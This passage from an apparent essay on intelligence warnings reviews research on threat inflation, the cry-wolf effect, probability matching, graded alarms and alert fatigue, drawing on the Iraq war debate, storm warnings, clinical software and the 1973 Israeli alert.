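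An honest service that warns of rare attacks can still lose its credibility, because a false alarm does not reveal whether the warning was honest. Suppose a leader thinks the odds are four to one that a service is honest, and the service puts the chance of an attack at 70%. No attack follows 30% of the time if the service is honest and 90% of the time if it inflates its warnings. An inflating service is thus three times as likely to produce a false alarm, and two in a row shift the leader's odds to nine to four against honesty. Yet an honest service would produce two in a row 9% of the time through bad luck.

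### Threat inflation in the Iraq debate

Political leaders also issue warnings, usually to the public or to a legislature. Kaufmann (2004), in *Threat Inflation and the Failure of the Marketplace of Ideas*, studied the American debate of 2002–03 about invading Iraq. The George W. Bush administration argued that Saddam Hussein was almost impossible to deter, that he was working with al-Qaeda, that he was close to acquiring nuclear weapons, and that he had chemical and biological weapons he could use against Americans. According to Kaufmann, virtually none of these claims held up, and the information needed to refute nearly all of them was available before the war.

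Kaufmann gives four signs that separate inflation from ordinary caution:

- The claims go beyond what disinterested experts would find plausible.
- The speaker makes worst-case claims on many questions that have little to do with one another. Honest errors on unrelated questions should fall in both directions.
- The speaker demands more proof of reassuring evidence than of alarming evidence.
- The argument is circular, as when officials cited Hussein's hostile intentions as evidence of his weapons and the weapons as evidence of his intentions.

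Kaufmann found all four in the administration's case. His evidence is particularly good on deterrence. In 2000 Condoleezza Rice, soon to be Bush's national security adviser, wrote that Iraq could not use weapons of mass destruction without bringing about its own destruction. In October 2002 the intelligence agencies' joint estimate judged Hussein unlikely to launch an unprovoked attack on the United States with them. Supporters of the war called Hussein reckless, and the analyst Kenneth Pollack cited seven of his past decisions as evidence. Kaufmann reviewed these decisions and thought that most did not support the claim. For instance, Pollack considered Iraq's confrontation with Syria in the mid-1970s a blunder, but Iraq had forced Syria to release water from the Euphrates.

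Kaufmann is less convincing when he says that the errors did not come from the intelligence agencies. He wrote a year before the Robb-Silberman commission reported, and its findings on the daily briefs show that the agencies themselves had overstated the evidence on weapons. Officials who chose the most alarming reports were therefore often selecting from material that already exaggerated the threat.

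The leader in Crawford and Sobel's model discounts the sender's claims because she knows how far their interests differ. The public did not discount the president's claims in this way, since many Americans had no reason to think that his interests differed from their own. Kaufmann also emphasises the president's control of secret intelligence, his authority in foreign policy, the weakness of the press and the opposition, and the shock of 11 September. He admits that one case cannot support a prediction, though he thinks that all of these conditions except the shock are built into American politics. In a later exchange, *Correspondence*, Krebs and Kaufmann (2005) offered competing explanations of the debate.

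*American Foreign Policy and The Politics of Fear*, a 2009 collection edited by Thrall and Cramer, defines threat inflation as an effort by elites to create concern beyond what disinterested analysis would justify. It compares four explanations. Realists think states exaggerate dangers because they cannot be sure of one another's intentions. Other scholars point to domestic politics, where leaders and interest groups gain from fear, or to psychology, which leads people to misjudge threats. Constructivists study how a society comes to share a belief about who its enemies are. These explanations suggest different remedies. Publishing the evidence may expose a politician who knows she is exaggerating, but it will do less to change the mind of one who sincerely believes the evidence shows that danger.

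Inflating a threat can also backfire when people believe it. In 1947 President Harry Truman described communism as a global danger to win money for Greece and Turkey, and he got it. Rosenberg recounts how Truman's opponents then used the same argument to demand help for the Chinese Nationalists in their civil war against the communists. Truman thought such aid would be "pouring money down a rat hole", but in 1948 he approved it to protect his plans for Europe.

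### Judging inflation without hindsight

Accusations of inflation usually come after the threat has failed to appear, when the weakness of the evidence seems obvious. Friedman (2025), citing Robert Jervis's work on Iraq, cautions that a judgement that turned out to be wrong may still have been reasonable. To show that an analyst inflated a threat, a critic has to establish what the evidence supported when the analyst wrote.

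Kaufmann's first sign is meant to supply that standard, but it depends on finding disinterested experts, and both sides in a bitter debate will claim to have them. Comparing documents from the same period is often easier. The daily briefs and the joint estimate on Iraq came from the same agencies and drew on much the same intelligence, so if the briefs sounded more alarming, hindsight cannot explain the difference. A critic can likewise compare a headline with its article, or a minister's speech with the estimate she received. These comparisons cannot detect inflation in the underlying estimate if every later document repeats it faithfully. To detect that, someone has to check how many independent sources were behind the original reports.

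## How false alarms lower belief in the next warning

Researchers have looked for the cry-wolf effect by threatening volunteers with electric shocks, giving students unreliable alarms and comparing tornado deaths across the United States. In laboratory experiments, false alarms usually make people slower or less willing to respond to the next alarm. Results from outside the laboratory conflict, and some studies of storm warnings have found no effect.

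### Cancelled shocks

In *Cry Wolf* (1984), the psychologist Shlomo Breznitz reported a long series of experiments on false alarms. An experimenter told volunteers to expect an electric shock, called it off, and then threatened them with another. Breznitz wanted to know how much less the new threat affected them. He called the threat's loss of credibility the "false alarm effect".

In one version, volunteers received three warnings over the three minutes before the shock. They could take protective action at any time before it came, and most who did acted immediately after the first warning. This let Breznitz compare how frightened people were with what they did, and false alarms affected both. He suspected that the timing of the decision linked fear and action, so in his next experiment he used instructions to control when volunteers decided. He considered the effects strong and reliable,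 and studied personality differences only after establishing them.

Fear alone is an ambiguous measure of belief. A volunteer who is calmer the second time may doubt that the shock will come, or she may have learned that she can bear the wait. Protective behaviour is a more relevant measure for a defender, since a prime minister who no longer feels alarmed can still call up the reserves.

Breznitz also distinguished "naive" dangers, such as storms, from "cynical" ones, such as enemies, who can take advantage of people's doubts. An enemy may cause false alarms on purpose so that the defender dismisses the true one. Experiments with shocks or weather forecasts don't include an opponent who does this, so they may understate the problem for an intelligence service.

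Breznitz then tested whether explaining the cause of a false alarm restores credibility. The UCL Warning Research Centre's *False alarms and near misses* (2023) recommends openness because it can reduce scepticism and raise trust in the message and its source. An explanation should help most when it gives people a reason to treat the next warning differently. If a faulty sensor caused the last alarm and engineers have replaced it, the old record is weak evidence about the new sensor. If an agency says only that it acted out of caution, people have no reason to expect its next warning to be more accurate.

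More accurate forecasts may not be enough to win trust back. In an experiment at the University of Washington, students used temperature forecasts to decide whether to salt a town's roads. Students who began with a run of poor forecasts did not regain their trust when the forecasts improved.

### Answering alarms as often as they are true

People who hear many alarms of known reliability tend to respond to about the share they expect to be true, a behaviour psychologists call probability matching. If 30% of the alarms are true, they respond to roughly 30%. Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995), in *Human Probability Matching Behaviour In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability*, found this in about 90% of their participants. The rest responded either to every alarm or to none.

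Matching is usually a bad policy. If 30% of alarms are true and they all look alike, someone who answers 30% of them has no way to pick the true ones. Under the cost-loss rule, she should answer all of them if acting is worthwhile at a 30% chance, and none otherwise. The minority who answered all or none of the alarms did better than the matchers if they chose correctly between the two.

The loss can be very large when attacks are rare. In the earlier example, 18 of the system's 517 alarms were true. A leader who matched the share of alarms she acted on to the share that were true would act on about 18 of them, and since she would be choosing blindly, she would probably prevent less than one attack. Her total costs would be about £1,973 million, compared with £2,000 million for ignoring every alarm and £1,234 million for acting on every one. She would pay nearly as much as if she had no warning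 system, while believing she was giving the warnings the weight they deserved.

In Roulston and Smith's simplest model, a forecaster who warns at 30% gets action on 30% of her warnings. Those warnings would cover every probability from 30% to 100%, so on average 65% of them would come true, and people who matched their response rate to the warnings' accuracy would act on 65%. The users in this model are therefore much less tolerant of false alarms than people who match.

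Some apparent matching may be sensible. Real alarms seldom look alike, and a person who answers three in ten may be choosing those with the best evidence. A leader who acts on three warnings backed by satellite photographs and ignores seven based on rumours has the same response rate as a matcher, but she will do much better if the photographs are more reliable than the rumours.

### What false alarms do to trust in silence

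An alarm system affects people both when it sounds and when it is silent, so researchers such as Meyer, Wiczorek and Günzler (*Measures of reliance and compliance in aided visual scanning*) distinguish compliance from reliance. Compliance is acting when the alarm sounds, as when a night watchman runs to the gate at the bell. Reliance is refraining from one's own precautions while the alarm is silent, as when the watchman reads his newspaper because the bell has not rung.

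One might expect false alarms to reduce only compliance (responding when an alarm sounds) and misses to reduce only reliance (trusting that all is well when it is silent). A watchman whose bell often rings for nothing but always rings for a burglar has good reason to doubt it when it rings, but can safely trust its silence.

Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006), in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, tested this on 32 students at the University of Illinois. Each student used a joystick to keep a drifting target in place while watching a deliberately awkward gauge for system failures. After some practice, they completed 80 trials of 30 seconds each, half of which included a failure. One group had no alarm and another had a perfect one. A third group's alarm sounded for all 40 failures but also gave 32 false alarms, so 44% of its alarms were false. The last group's alarm never sounded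 falsely but missed 32 of the 40 failures.

| Alarm | True alarms that students accepted | Average time to respond after a true alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 96% | 0.41 seconds |
| Many false alarms | 93% | 1.69 seconds |
| Many misses | 100% | 0.37 seconds |
| No alarm | – | 0.91 seconds |

Students with the false-alarm-prone system still accepted nearly all its true alarms, but they took about four times as long to answer as students with the perfect system, and longer than students with no alarm at all. Dixon and his colleagues think these students were checking the gauge before they answered. The checking worked fairly well, since they accepted only about a third of the false alarms.

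False alarms also reduced reliance. The alarm prone to false alarms never missed a failure, so students could have ignored the gauge whenever it was silent. But during those periods they tracked the target significantly worse than students with the perfect alarm, presumably because they kept looking at the gauge. Misses reduced reliance too but had no detectable effect on compliance, and students responded at once when the miss-prone alarm sounded.

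Dixon and colleagues offer several explanations. The false-alarm group heard far more alarms, and each may have distracted them from the joystick. False alarms are also easier to notice than misses, so students may have concluded that the system was unreliable without considering what kind of mistake it made. Or they may have looked at the gauge to prepare for the next alarm, although this did not make them faster.

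The experiment had only about eight students in each group, and the researchers told them beforehand what sort of errors to expect, so some of the effect could come from that description rather than from experiencing false alarms. The experiment still suggests two ways false alarms could harm intelligence warning that a leader's record of decisions might not show. After several false warnings, she may continue to act on warnings but demand confirmation first, which uses up the time the warning gave her. She may also start reading raw intelligence reports on quiet days because she no longer trusts the service to tell her when something is wrong.

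The siren in Carnation, a small town in Washington State, has given many false alarms. One resident told Nautilus that if it sounded again, she would feel a rush of panic but would wait to find out whether the danger was real. She said waiting was probably the wrong decision.

### Tornadoes and hurricanes

American tornado warnings offer a natural test because the false alarm ratio differs from place to place. Simmons and Sutter (2009), in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, used a regression model to compare tornado casualties from 1986 to 2004 in areas with different ratios. The model controlled for the strength of each tornado, how often the area had tornadoes, and how much notice people received. A one-standard-deviation increase in the local false alarm ratio was associated with 12–29% more deaths and 14–32% more injuries.

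That is a large effect, and it is measured in deaths and injuries rather than questionnaire answers. But the model includes no direct observations of people hearing a warning and ignoring it. Areas where tornadoes are hard to forecast may differ in other ways that make tornadoes deadlier, and a regression can adjust only for measured differences.

For *Cry Wolf Effect?*, Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019) ran four online surveys in the summer of 2016, with 4,162 adults in twelve south-eastern states, and matched the answers to five years of tornado warning records for each county. About a quarter of the respondents lived in mobile homes, which give little protection in a tornado. The average false alarm ratio in respondents' counties was about 87%. For around 30% of respondents it was 100%, meaning no observed tornado had followed any of the county's warnings.

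Neither the actual false alarm ratio nor the number of warnings predicted whether people said they had taken protective action. Respondents' impressions of how common false alarms were did not match the records, and they generally overestimated the warnings' accuracy. Surprisingly, those who thought false alarms were more common were *more* likely to take protective action.

The wording of the questions may explain this last result. The questions were about how frequent false alarms were in the respondent's area, not what share of warnings were false. Someone who lives where storms are common, or who follows the forecasts closely, will remember more false alarms and may also be more ready to take shelter. That would explain why people who thought the alerts were accurate were also more likely to act. Collecting supplies also counted as protective action, so the surveys might miss people who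 have stopped going to the basement but still look for a torch.

Lim and colleagues review earlier studies with conflicting results. A survey of 804 people by Trainor and colleagues found, like theirs, that a county's actual false alarm ratio did not predict people's impressions of it, but the ratio did predict how people responded to warnings. This is hard to explain unless people absorb the record in some way that the questions did not capture, or something else about those counties affects both the ratio and the responses. Ripberger and colleagues found that false alarms and missed tornadoes both lowered trust in the National Weather Service and people's intention to respond. Lindell and colleagues found only a weak tendency for people with experience of false alarms to expect to shelter less, and it could have been due to chance.

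Evacuating for a hurricane tries people's patience more than sheltering from a tornado, because families may have to leave home for days. Kirstin Dow and Susan Cutter (1998) studied people on the South Carolina coast whom officials had urged to leave before Hurricanes Bertha and Fran in 1996. Both storms came ashore in North Carolina instead. Dow and Cutter found that these false alarms had little influence on people's decisions about whether to evacuate.

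An experiment can avoid differences between places by giving similar people different numbers of false alarms. LeClerc and Joslyn (2015), in *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather‐Related Decision Making*, did this with the road-salting task. Participants saw a forecast of the overnight low temperature and advice from a decision aid, then either paid to salt the roads or risked ice.

*Bad Weather Warnings Most Effective If Probability Included*, a press release carried by PR Newswire and InsuranceNewsNet, gives some results from the experiment, which had 354 participants. When the aid issued nine more false alarms, so that 38 of its 56 recommendations to salt were wrong, participants were less likely to follow its advice. The effect was moderate. Lim and colleagues nevertheless list the experiment among the evidence against a cry-wolf effect, because reducing the false alarm ratio did not significantly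 improve compliance. Both findings can be true, since more false alarms may reduce compliance even if a modest cut in false alarms does not visibly improve it. In that case, a service might not repair its reputation by warning slightly less often.

### Why the results differ

False alarms cannot lower people's belief in the next warning by much if people do not know the alarms were false. In the Illinois experiment, the screen flashed green or red after every trial to tell students whether they had been right. Outside the laboratory, a family that spends twenty minutes in a hallway during a tornado warning may never learn whether a tornado formed.

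Near misses complicate the count further. Forecasters score a warning as false if the tornado comes at a different place or time than predicted, but some residents surveyed by Trainor and colleagues regarded such a tornado as a near miss. A family that sees news footage of wreckage in the next town has, if anything, more reason to believe the next warning. South Carolinians could likewise see that Bertha and Fran were real hurricanes that had turned aside. A postponed attack is also a near miss, but the public can't see the evidence, so Hitler's cancelled dates in 1939 and 1940 looked like errors to the Dutch.

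This may help explain why people forgive some forecasters and not others. When a hurricane changes course, people can see why the warning was wrong without taking the agency's word for it. An intelligence service usually has to ask people to trust its explanation of why no attack came, which may depend on secrets it cannot publish or on an enemy decision it does not understand.

People may also tolerate false storm warnings because responding often takes little time or effort, such as a few minutes sheltering in a hallway. This fits the tornado surveys but not the hurricane study, where false alarms had little influence even though evacuation is expensive and disruptive. People on the coast may have weighed the expense against the danger to their lives, or visible near misses may have preserved their trust in forecasters. The studies differ in too many respects for a comparison to show which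 explanation is right.

People also respond differently when they can check the threat for themselves. Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009), in *False alerts in air traffic control conflict alerting system*, looked for a cry-wolf effect among air traffic controllers, whose equipment alerts them when two aircraft are getting too close. They found no sign that controllers at centres with more false alerts ignored true ones or responded to them more slowly. Controllers often redirected an aircraft before the alert sounded, because they were already watching the traffic on radar. They depended on the alarm less than a coastal family would when deciding whether to evacuate, or a prime minister would when deciding how to respond to a warning.

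The field studies that found no effect suggest that a high false alarm ratio is not enough to cause disbelief. People must also notice the false alarms and blame the warner for them. When an intelligence service warns a small group of leaders about secret enemy plans, the leaders are likely to do both.

### Stating a probability

If people lose trust because a confident warning was wrong, a warner might keep their trust by stating how confident she is. If a forecaster gives a 20% chance of frost and the night stays mild, nobody can fairly say she was wrong.

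Further experiments at the University of Washington used the same road-salting task to test the effect of giving students probabilities and advice. The penalty for an icy road was about six times the price of salting it, so students should have salted whenever the chance of frost was at least 17%. In an experiment with 170 students, some saw only the expected temperature, while others also saw the chance of frost and a recommendation. Students with the extra information made better decisions, and their expected losses were about 6–8% lower. Some of them saw the chance as a percentage and others as a frequency, such as "20 out of 100 days like this", but trust rose significantly only among those who saw the frequency.

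Seeing the probability of frost did not stop students from neglecting worthwhile precautions when frost was unlikely, a mistake that matters a great deal for rare threats. Salting was worthwhile when the chance of frost was between 17% and 23%, but students given both a probability and a recommendation failed to salt on more than half of these nights, about as often as students who saw only the temperature. In an earlier experiment, students given a recommendation without a probability made this mistake less often than the others, on 43% of such nights against 52%. Low probabilities may have reassured students even when they were high enough to justify salting.

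A leader who hears that the chance of attack is 3.5% could take it as a reason to relax, even when the cost-loss rule calls for an alert at 2%. Giving the figure is honest and will protect the service's reputation if nothing happens, but the service could also tell her what it implies: "The chance is about 3.5%, and an alert is worthwhile above 2%." Bolton and Katok's experiment supports combining a probability with a recommendation. In their game, probabilities were better at persuading people to take an unusual precaution, and flat recommendations were better at persuading them to carry on as normal. A forecast that gave both captured most of the benefit of each.

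Explaining the logic of the advice is less promising. In one of the road-salting experiments, researchers gave some students the mathematics behind the recommendations and told others that salting on some mild nights would be worthwhile over the long run. Neither explanation raised trust or improved decisions compared with the plain advice. A paragraph about base rates at the top of an intelligence report would probably not preserve a leader's trust either, although a longer conversation might.

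A service can inflate numbers as easily as words, but the leader can at least check the numbers against what happened.

### Graded alarms

A service that has only one kind of warning must use it for both a rumour and a captured battle plan. The many false alarms based on rumours then lower belief in a warning based on the plan. A graded alarm has several levels that show how strong the evidence is, so recipients can tell the two kinds of warning apart.

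Robert Sorkin, Barry Kantowitz and Susan Kantowitz tested graded alarms in *Likelihood Alarm Displays* (1988). Participants tracked a target while monitoring numbers for signs of a condition. An automatic system told them how likely the condition was, using either coloured lights or a synthetic voice. Participants used this information in their decisions, and the alarms could help them divide their attention between the tasks without necessarily adding to their workload.

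The attack-warning example shows how much a service could gain from the same evidence. Suppose it replaces its single alarm with three levels, set at the low, medium and high thresholds described earlier:

| Level | Alarms in 10,000 days | True alarms | Share that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red: above the high threshold | about 19 | 9 | 47% |
| Orange: between medium and high | about 96 | 6 | 6% |
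| Yellow: between low and medium | about 403 | 3 | under 1% |

When an alert is worthwhile at 2%, the leader should act on every red and orange alarm but no yellow ones. Her total costs would be about £777 million, the same as with the medium threshold. She would also hear about weaker evidence that a service using only the medium threshold would not report, and she could use it to order more reconnaissance.

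Grading would help even if she kept matching probabilities. She would act on about half of the red alerts, 6% of the orange ones and hardly any yellow ones. She would still act on about 18 alerts in total, but would prevent four or five attacks instead of fewer than one, because most of the alerts she acted on would be backed by strong evidence.

She would still have to recognise that an orange alarm deserves action. About 94% of orange alarms are false, and the road-salting students were poor at acting on probabilities that were low but still justified action. A service that feared being ignored might raise orange alarms to red, and red alarms would then lose credibility as the word "imminent" did. Grading protects credibility only if the service doesn't inflate the levels, and some governments that issued colour-coded terrorism warnings to the public had trouble keeping the levels meaningful.

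### From students to heads of government

None of these studies tested senior officials. The Illinois and Washington experiments used students, and the field studies looked at residents of places threatened by storms. The only professionals studied were controllers, who could see the danger for themselves on radar.

Students in the Illinois experiment who had the false-alarm-prone system heard 72 alarms in 40 minutes of trials and learned after each one whether it was correct. A head of government may hear a serious warning of attack only a few times a year, from people she knows, and may never find out whether a quiet month meant that the warning was wrong. With so few cases, she has little basis for matching her responses to a known rate. One vivid false alarm could therefore affect her more than it would a student, but she could also discount it more easily as a special case.

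Unlike the participants, a policymaker can question the analyst, ask for the sources or order more reconnaissance before she decides, and her advisers may remember that an earlier warning was a near miss. These advantages should reduce the harm from false alarms if there is time to use them. In a fast crisis, the same questions cause the kind of delay that Dixon and colleagues measured, but it lasts hours instead of seconds and is much harder to make up.

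An official's decision to respond also has far greater consequences than a decision to salt a road, so she may refuse to act on a warning that she fully believes. If an experiment recorded only whether people acted, researchers would mistake her refusal for disbelief. To measure the cry-wolf effect in officials, researchers would also have to ask them what they believed, preferably before anyone knew whether the attack would come.

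## How the number of alerts wears down attention

A leader who believes every warning she receives may still respond to fewer of them as their number grows. Habituation and lack of time can both cause this, even when there are no false alarms. New warnings can also make her forget earlier ones. A defence minister who receives ten true warnings a week may have forgotten Monday's by Thursday, because she has read six more since.

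### Telling inattention from disbelief

An experimenter can separate these effects from lost belief by changing the number of warnings while keeping their accuracy the same. Suppose one group of officials receives five warnings a month and another receives twenty, and 30% come true in both groups. If the second group responds less, the false alarm ratio cannot be the reason. But the second group also receives 14 false alarms a month instead of three or four, and that number alone might reduce belief. A cleaner test uses warnings that are always true, or messages that make no prediction.

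The causes should also respond differently to a change in conditions. Habituation should weaken after a rest or when the signal looks different, but disbelief should persist in both cases. A shortage of time should matter only when many items arrive together.

*Tuning Out Security Warnings* (Vance, Jenkins and colleagues, 2018) summarises a 2014 online experiment in which Bravo-Lillo and colleagues showed people the same message box at one of four frequencies and then changed its contents. Showing the box more often cut the share of people who noticed the change immediately to about a third. The experiment came close to isolating the effect of repetition. The box contained no forecast that could prove wrong, so the cry-wolf effect is an unlikely explanation.

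### Computer security warnings

Habituation starts quickly. In *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain*, Anderson, Kirwan and colleagues used functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) to measure people's brain activity as they looked at security warnings. Activity in the brain's visual processing centres dropped sharply the second time a person saw a warning, and fell further after that. It fell less for "polymorphic" warnings, whose appearance changed each time.

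Vance and colleagues tested whether tiredness could explain the decline in attention and whether attention recovered overnight. They scanned the brains of 15 people on five consecutive days while tracking their eye movements. Each day, participants saw 40 warnings four times each. Twenty kept the same form, and the other 20 appeared with a symbol, a red background, a shaking movement or a zoom. The researchers mixed in pictures of ordinary software, including 20 new ones each day. Tiredness would weaken the response to new pictures too, so any additional decline for repeated images would suggest habituation.

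On average, participants' eyes settled on 9.1 points per image on the first day and 7.4 on the fifth. Attention partly recovered overnight, but not enough to make up for the decline. The changing warnings held attention better throughout the week. Nothing happened after any of the warnings, so the participants had no evidence that they were false. But they were rating pictures while inside a scanner and made no decisions about their own safety.

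The same researchers then ran a field experiment with 102 students. Each weekday for three weeks, the students downloaded and ranked three phone apps from an online store that the researchers had secretly built. Before each download, a notice listed what the app wanted permission to do, and the student accepted or refused. Of the 7,248 notices, 2,695 included a risky permission, such as charging the student's credit card, and the rest listed only harmless ones, such as setting an alarm. The researchers had told the students to refuse apps that asked for risky permissions, and had tested them on which permissions were risky.

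Students refused 87% of the risky apps at the start. By the end of three weeks, the refusal rate had fallen to 55% among students whose notices always looked the same and to 76% among those whose notices kept changing. These declines occurred even though students saw fewer than five notices a day on average. After a break of at least a day, the odds that a student would refuse a risky app roughly doubled, although that estimate is imprecise.

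The students still knew which permissions were dangerous. In a closing survey, they rated their concern at an average of 6.0 out of 7 for the risky ones and 2.0 for the harmless ones. That fits habituation, but disbelief may also have contributed. A student who installed a risky app in the first week and found no strange charge on her card had some reason to doubt the next notice, though a new design would seem to give her little reason to believe the notices again. The harmless notices probably mattered too, because accepting was right nearly two-thirds of the time and could easily become automatic.

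### Reminders in clinical software

Clinicians see far more alerts than the students did. *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) covers 112 clinicians at a network of health centres in and around New York. Between January 2010 and June 2013, their software gave them 1,266,325 reminders about recommended care, such as vaccinations, and 326,203 alerts about drug interactions and allergies. The typical clinician accepted about 19% of the reminders. Clinicians accepted fewer than 1% of the drug alerts, so that rate could not fall much further.

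A clinician's acceptance rate was 30% lower for each additional reminder she received per patient visit. It was also 10% lower for each five-percentage-point increase in the share of reminders that repeated one she had already seen about the same patient that year. These declines are relative, so a 30% drop takes an acceptance rate from 40% to 28%. The following table applies the 30% figure to an imaginary clinician who accepts 40% of reminders when she gets one per visit.

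| Reminders per visit | Chance that she accepts each one | Average number accepted per visit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 0.40 |
| 2 | 28% | 0.56 |
| 3 | 20% | 0.59 |
| 4 | 14% | 0.55 |
| 5 | 10% | 0.48 |

A clinician who receives four or more reminders accepts fewer in total than she would have with three. The median clinician in the study received 3.2 per visit.

The table is based on the assumption that extra reminders cause the decline. The study cannot prove this, because Ancker and colleagues compared clinicians with one another and did not change how many reminders anyone received. Clinicians who received more reminders may have had patients for whom ignoring a reminder was more often correct. However, clinicians who received more *drug alerts* per visit accepted more reminders, which conflicts with a simple overload explanation. An influential earlier review cited by Ancker and colleagues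 found no relationship across studies between the number of alerts and the share that clinicians overrode.

The number of reminders in a single visit made a difference, but the number of patients a clinician saw in a year had no detectable effect. This fits a shortage of time or concentration at the moment of decision. The effect of repeated reminders is harder to interpret because they could reduce belief in the reminders as well as attention to them. A clinician who has already rejected a reminder for good reason learns nothing from seeing it again, and Ancker and colleagues treat such repeats as similar to false alarms.

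To look for habituation, the researchers followed six newly introduced reminders. Acceptance peaked early and then fell for only one, which was for flu vaccination in older patients, probably because more patients had been vaccinated elsewhere as the season went on. The researchers concluded that clinicians did not become desensitised. But these clinicians typically received more than 4,000 reminders a year, so they may have become used to the format long before the new ones appeared. In an earlier trial that the paper cites, doctors' response rate to alerts about recruiting patients for research fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks.

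### When one message displaces another

Alerts can also interfere with one another in memory. Baseman, Revere and colleagues (2013), in *Public health communications and alert fatigue*, sent messages about real public health events to doctors, pharmacists, vets and other health workers in King County, Washington. Five to ten days after each message, they telephoned people and asked what it had been about. They also asked about an invented topic, to identify people who would claim to remember a message that was never sent. The 528 participants included a control group that received no messages.

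For each extra message per week that someone received from the local health department, the odds of recalling the study's message fell by 41%. An even chance of remembering it would drop to about 37%. The department's messages were ordinary advisories and guidelines, so even genuine messages could make a reader lose track of another. But the researchers did not control how many messages each person received. Much of the variation came from who had joined the department's mailing lists, and those people may have differed in other ways. People who had forgotten a message a week later may also still have acted on it.

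When alerts become more frequent, responses to important ones do not always slow as much as responses to minor ones. Johansson, Johannesson and colleagues (2025), in *Alarm Fatigue in the Emergency Department*, analysed 396,011 patient monitor alarms from three Swedish emergency departments over two months. Staff took a median of 11 seconds to confirm the most severe alarms and 132 seconds to confirm less severe ones. The median response slowed by one second for every 128 additional alarms an hour when the alarm was severe, and for every 4.8 additional alarms an hour when it was less severe. At those rates, an extra 250 alarms an hour would delay the response to a severe alarm by about two seconds and to a less severe one by about 52 seconds.

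The monitors used a different sound for each alarm level, which probably helped staff keep their responses to severe alarms from slowing. Some of the delay in responding to the other alarms may have been harmless, because those alarms stopped if the patient's readings returned to normal. Johansson and colleagues could not measure how many alarms were false, but one nurse they interviewed compared the alarms to the boy who cried wolf, so staff may have slowed partly because they no longer believed them.

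### What hospitals gained and lost by cutting alerts

The share of alerts that people override can fall even if nobody is paying more attention. Ancker and colleagues cite a hospital whose pharmacists overrode 93% of alerts before it retired irrelevant ones, and 86% afterwards. If the pharmacists had been accepting seven alerts in every 100, and the hospital removed 50 that they always overrode, they would now accept seven in 50, which is an override rate of 86%.

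Counting dangerous prescriptions is a better test. *The effect of computerised decision support alerts tailored to intensive care* (Bakker, Klopotowska and colleagues, 2024) describes a randomised trial with 9,887 patients in nine Dutch intensive care units. The units switched, in random order, to a system that warned doctors only about high-risk drug combinations. After adjustment for differences between patients and units, doctors gave 12% fewer high-risk combinations under the new system (margin of error 5% to 18%). Healthcare in Europe's *Reducing high-risk drug combinations in the ICU* reports that patients also had shorter stays, which makes a large hidden harm less likely.

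Only five of the nine units had been using such alerts before the trial. The new system added alerts in the other four, so a reduction in alerts cannot explain the whole 12%. The main outcome also excluded the lower-risk combinations that no longer triggered a warning, where one would expect any harm from the missing warnings to appear.

Removing alerts did have that drawback in Japan, though it was small. Takizawa, Nakayama and colleagues (2025), in *Physicians’ Perspectives on Prescription Alerts*, describe a university hospital that removed two types of alert, which together had interrupted doctors about 13,000 times a month. One appeared when a doctor prescribed a "powerful drug", and prescriptions for those drugs did not rise after it was removed. The other, introduced mainly because prescriptions for seven or more drugs reduced the hospital's payments, appeared when a doctor wrote one.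 The share of these prescriptions rose by about half a percentage point. Doctors had ranked this alert among the most annoying, yet it had apparently influenced some of them. The researchers observed no harm to patients, but they had no comparison hospital, and they tracked prescribing rather than attention to the remaining alerts.

Hospitals can also raise the threshold for an alarm. *Improving the Quality of Nursing Care Through Clinical Alarm Management*, a 2026 review, lists an American study in which nurses' monitors gave 43% fewer alarms that required no action after the limits for heart and breathing rates changed by 15%. The review reports no loss of safety. But patients whom only the old limits would have caught may be rare, so a study would need a great many patients to detect harm to them. Researchers often do not look for harm. Ten of 13 randomised trials of computerised prescribing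 alerts in *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes* did not report what happened to patients.

It is also unclear how long the benefits last. The Dutch trial lasted one year, so the units that switched last had used the new system only briefly by the end. The Japanese researchers followed prescriptions for a year after the change. In the app experiment, the group whose notices changed kept an advantage for three weeks, but its refusals were still falling.

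### Adding a true warning to a leader's reading

None of these people were reading intelligence, so applying the results to a leader's daily summary is an inference. The public health study is probably the closest comparison, because its readers received written messages about events that might or might not concern them. If leaders react similarly, an accurate but unimportant warning can reduce their response to an important one.

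An editor could allow for this when deciding whether to add a warning to the summary. Suppose the existing warnings would be worth *S* in total if the leader acted on all of them, and the new one would be worth *v*. If adding it lowers the leader's response to every item by 30%, as in the clinical table, it helps only when 0.7 × (*S* + *v*) is greater than *S*, so the new warning must be worth at least 43% as much as all the others combined. If the response falls by only 5%, the threshold is about 5%. Nobody knows how much a head of government's response would fall, but the drop is probably smaller when the summary clearly marks the gravest items, as the Swedish monitors did with sound.

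The clinical results also bear on Grabo's advice to repeat a warning for as long as the danger lasts. When clinicians in New York overrode a reminder the first time, they overrode about 88% of its later appearances for the same patient. They accepted the other one in eight, and even that rate could justify repeating a warning if the danger is an invasion. But clinicians who received more repeats accepted fewer reminders overall, so repeating a warning may also reduce the response to other warnings.

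Changing how a repeated warning looks might preserve some attention. The interagency committee that dropped its forecast of an offensive in Laos after eight weeks could have kept it and presented it differently, perhaps with a map of the latest troop movements or a briefing in person. The security researchers' designs are a less reliable model because one of them turned the background red. A leader could reasonably take that to mean the danger had grown, so using it without new evidence would inflate the threat.

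## Military alerts that passed without an attack

Egypt and Syria attacked Israel on 6 October 1973, less than five months after an Israeli alert had ended without a war. The evidence only partly supports the common view that Israel's leaders dismissed the autumn warnings because the attack they had prepared for in the spring never came. Many writers treat the case as the clearest military example of this cry-wolf effect, but the lack of an attack in the spring also raised the standing of a general who had said there would be no war, and years of Egyptian exercises had made an army massing on the Suez Canal look ordinary.

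### The alert of spring 1973

Israel had occupied Egypt's Sinai peninsula since the 1967 war, and reports that Egypt would fight to regain it had caused alarm before. On 1 December 1972, Prime Minister Golda Meir called a meeting about such reports. Defence Minister Moshe Dayan expected Egypt to start local shooting incidents along the Suez Canal early in 1973 rather than a full-scale war, according to the Israel State Archives' *December 1972*, but those months passed quietly.

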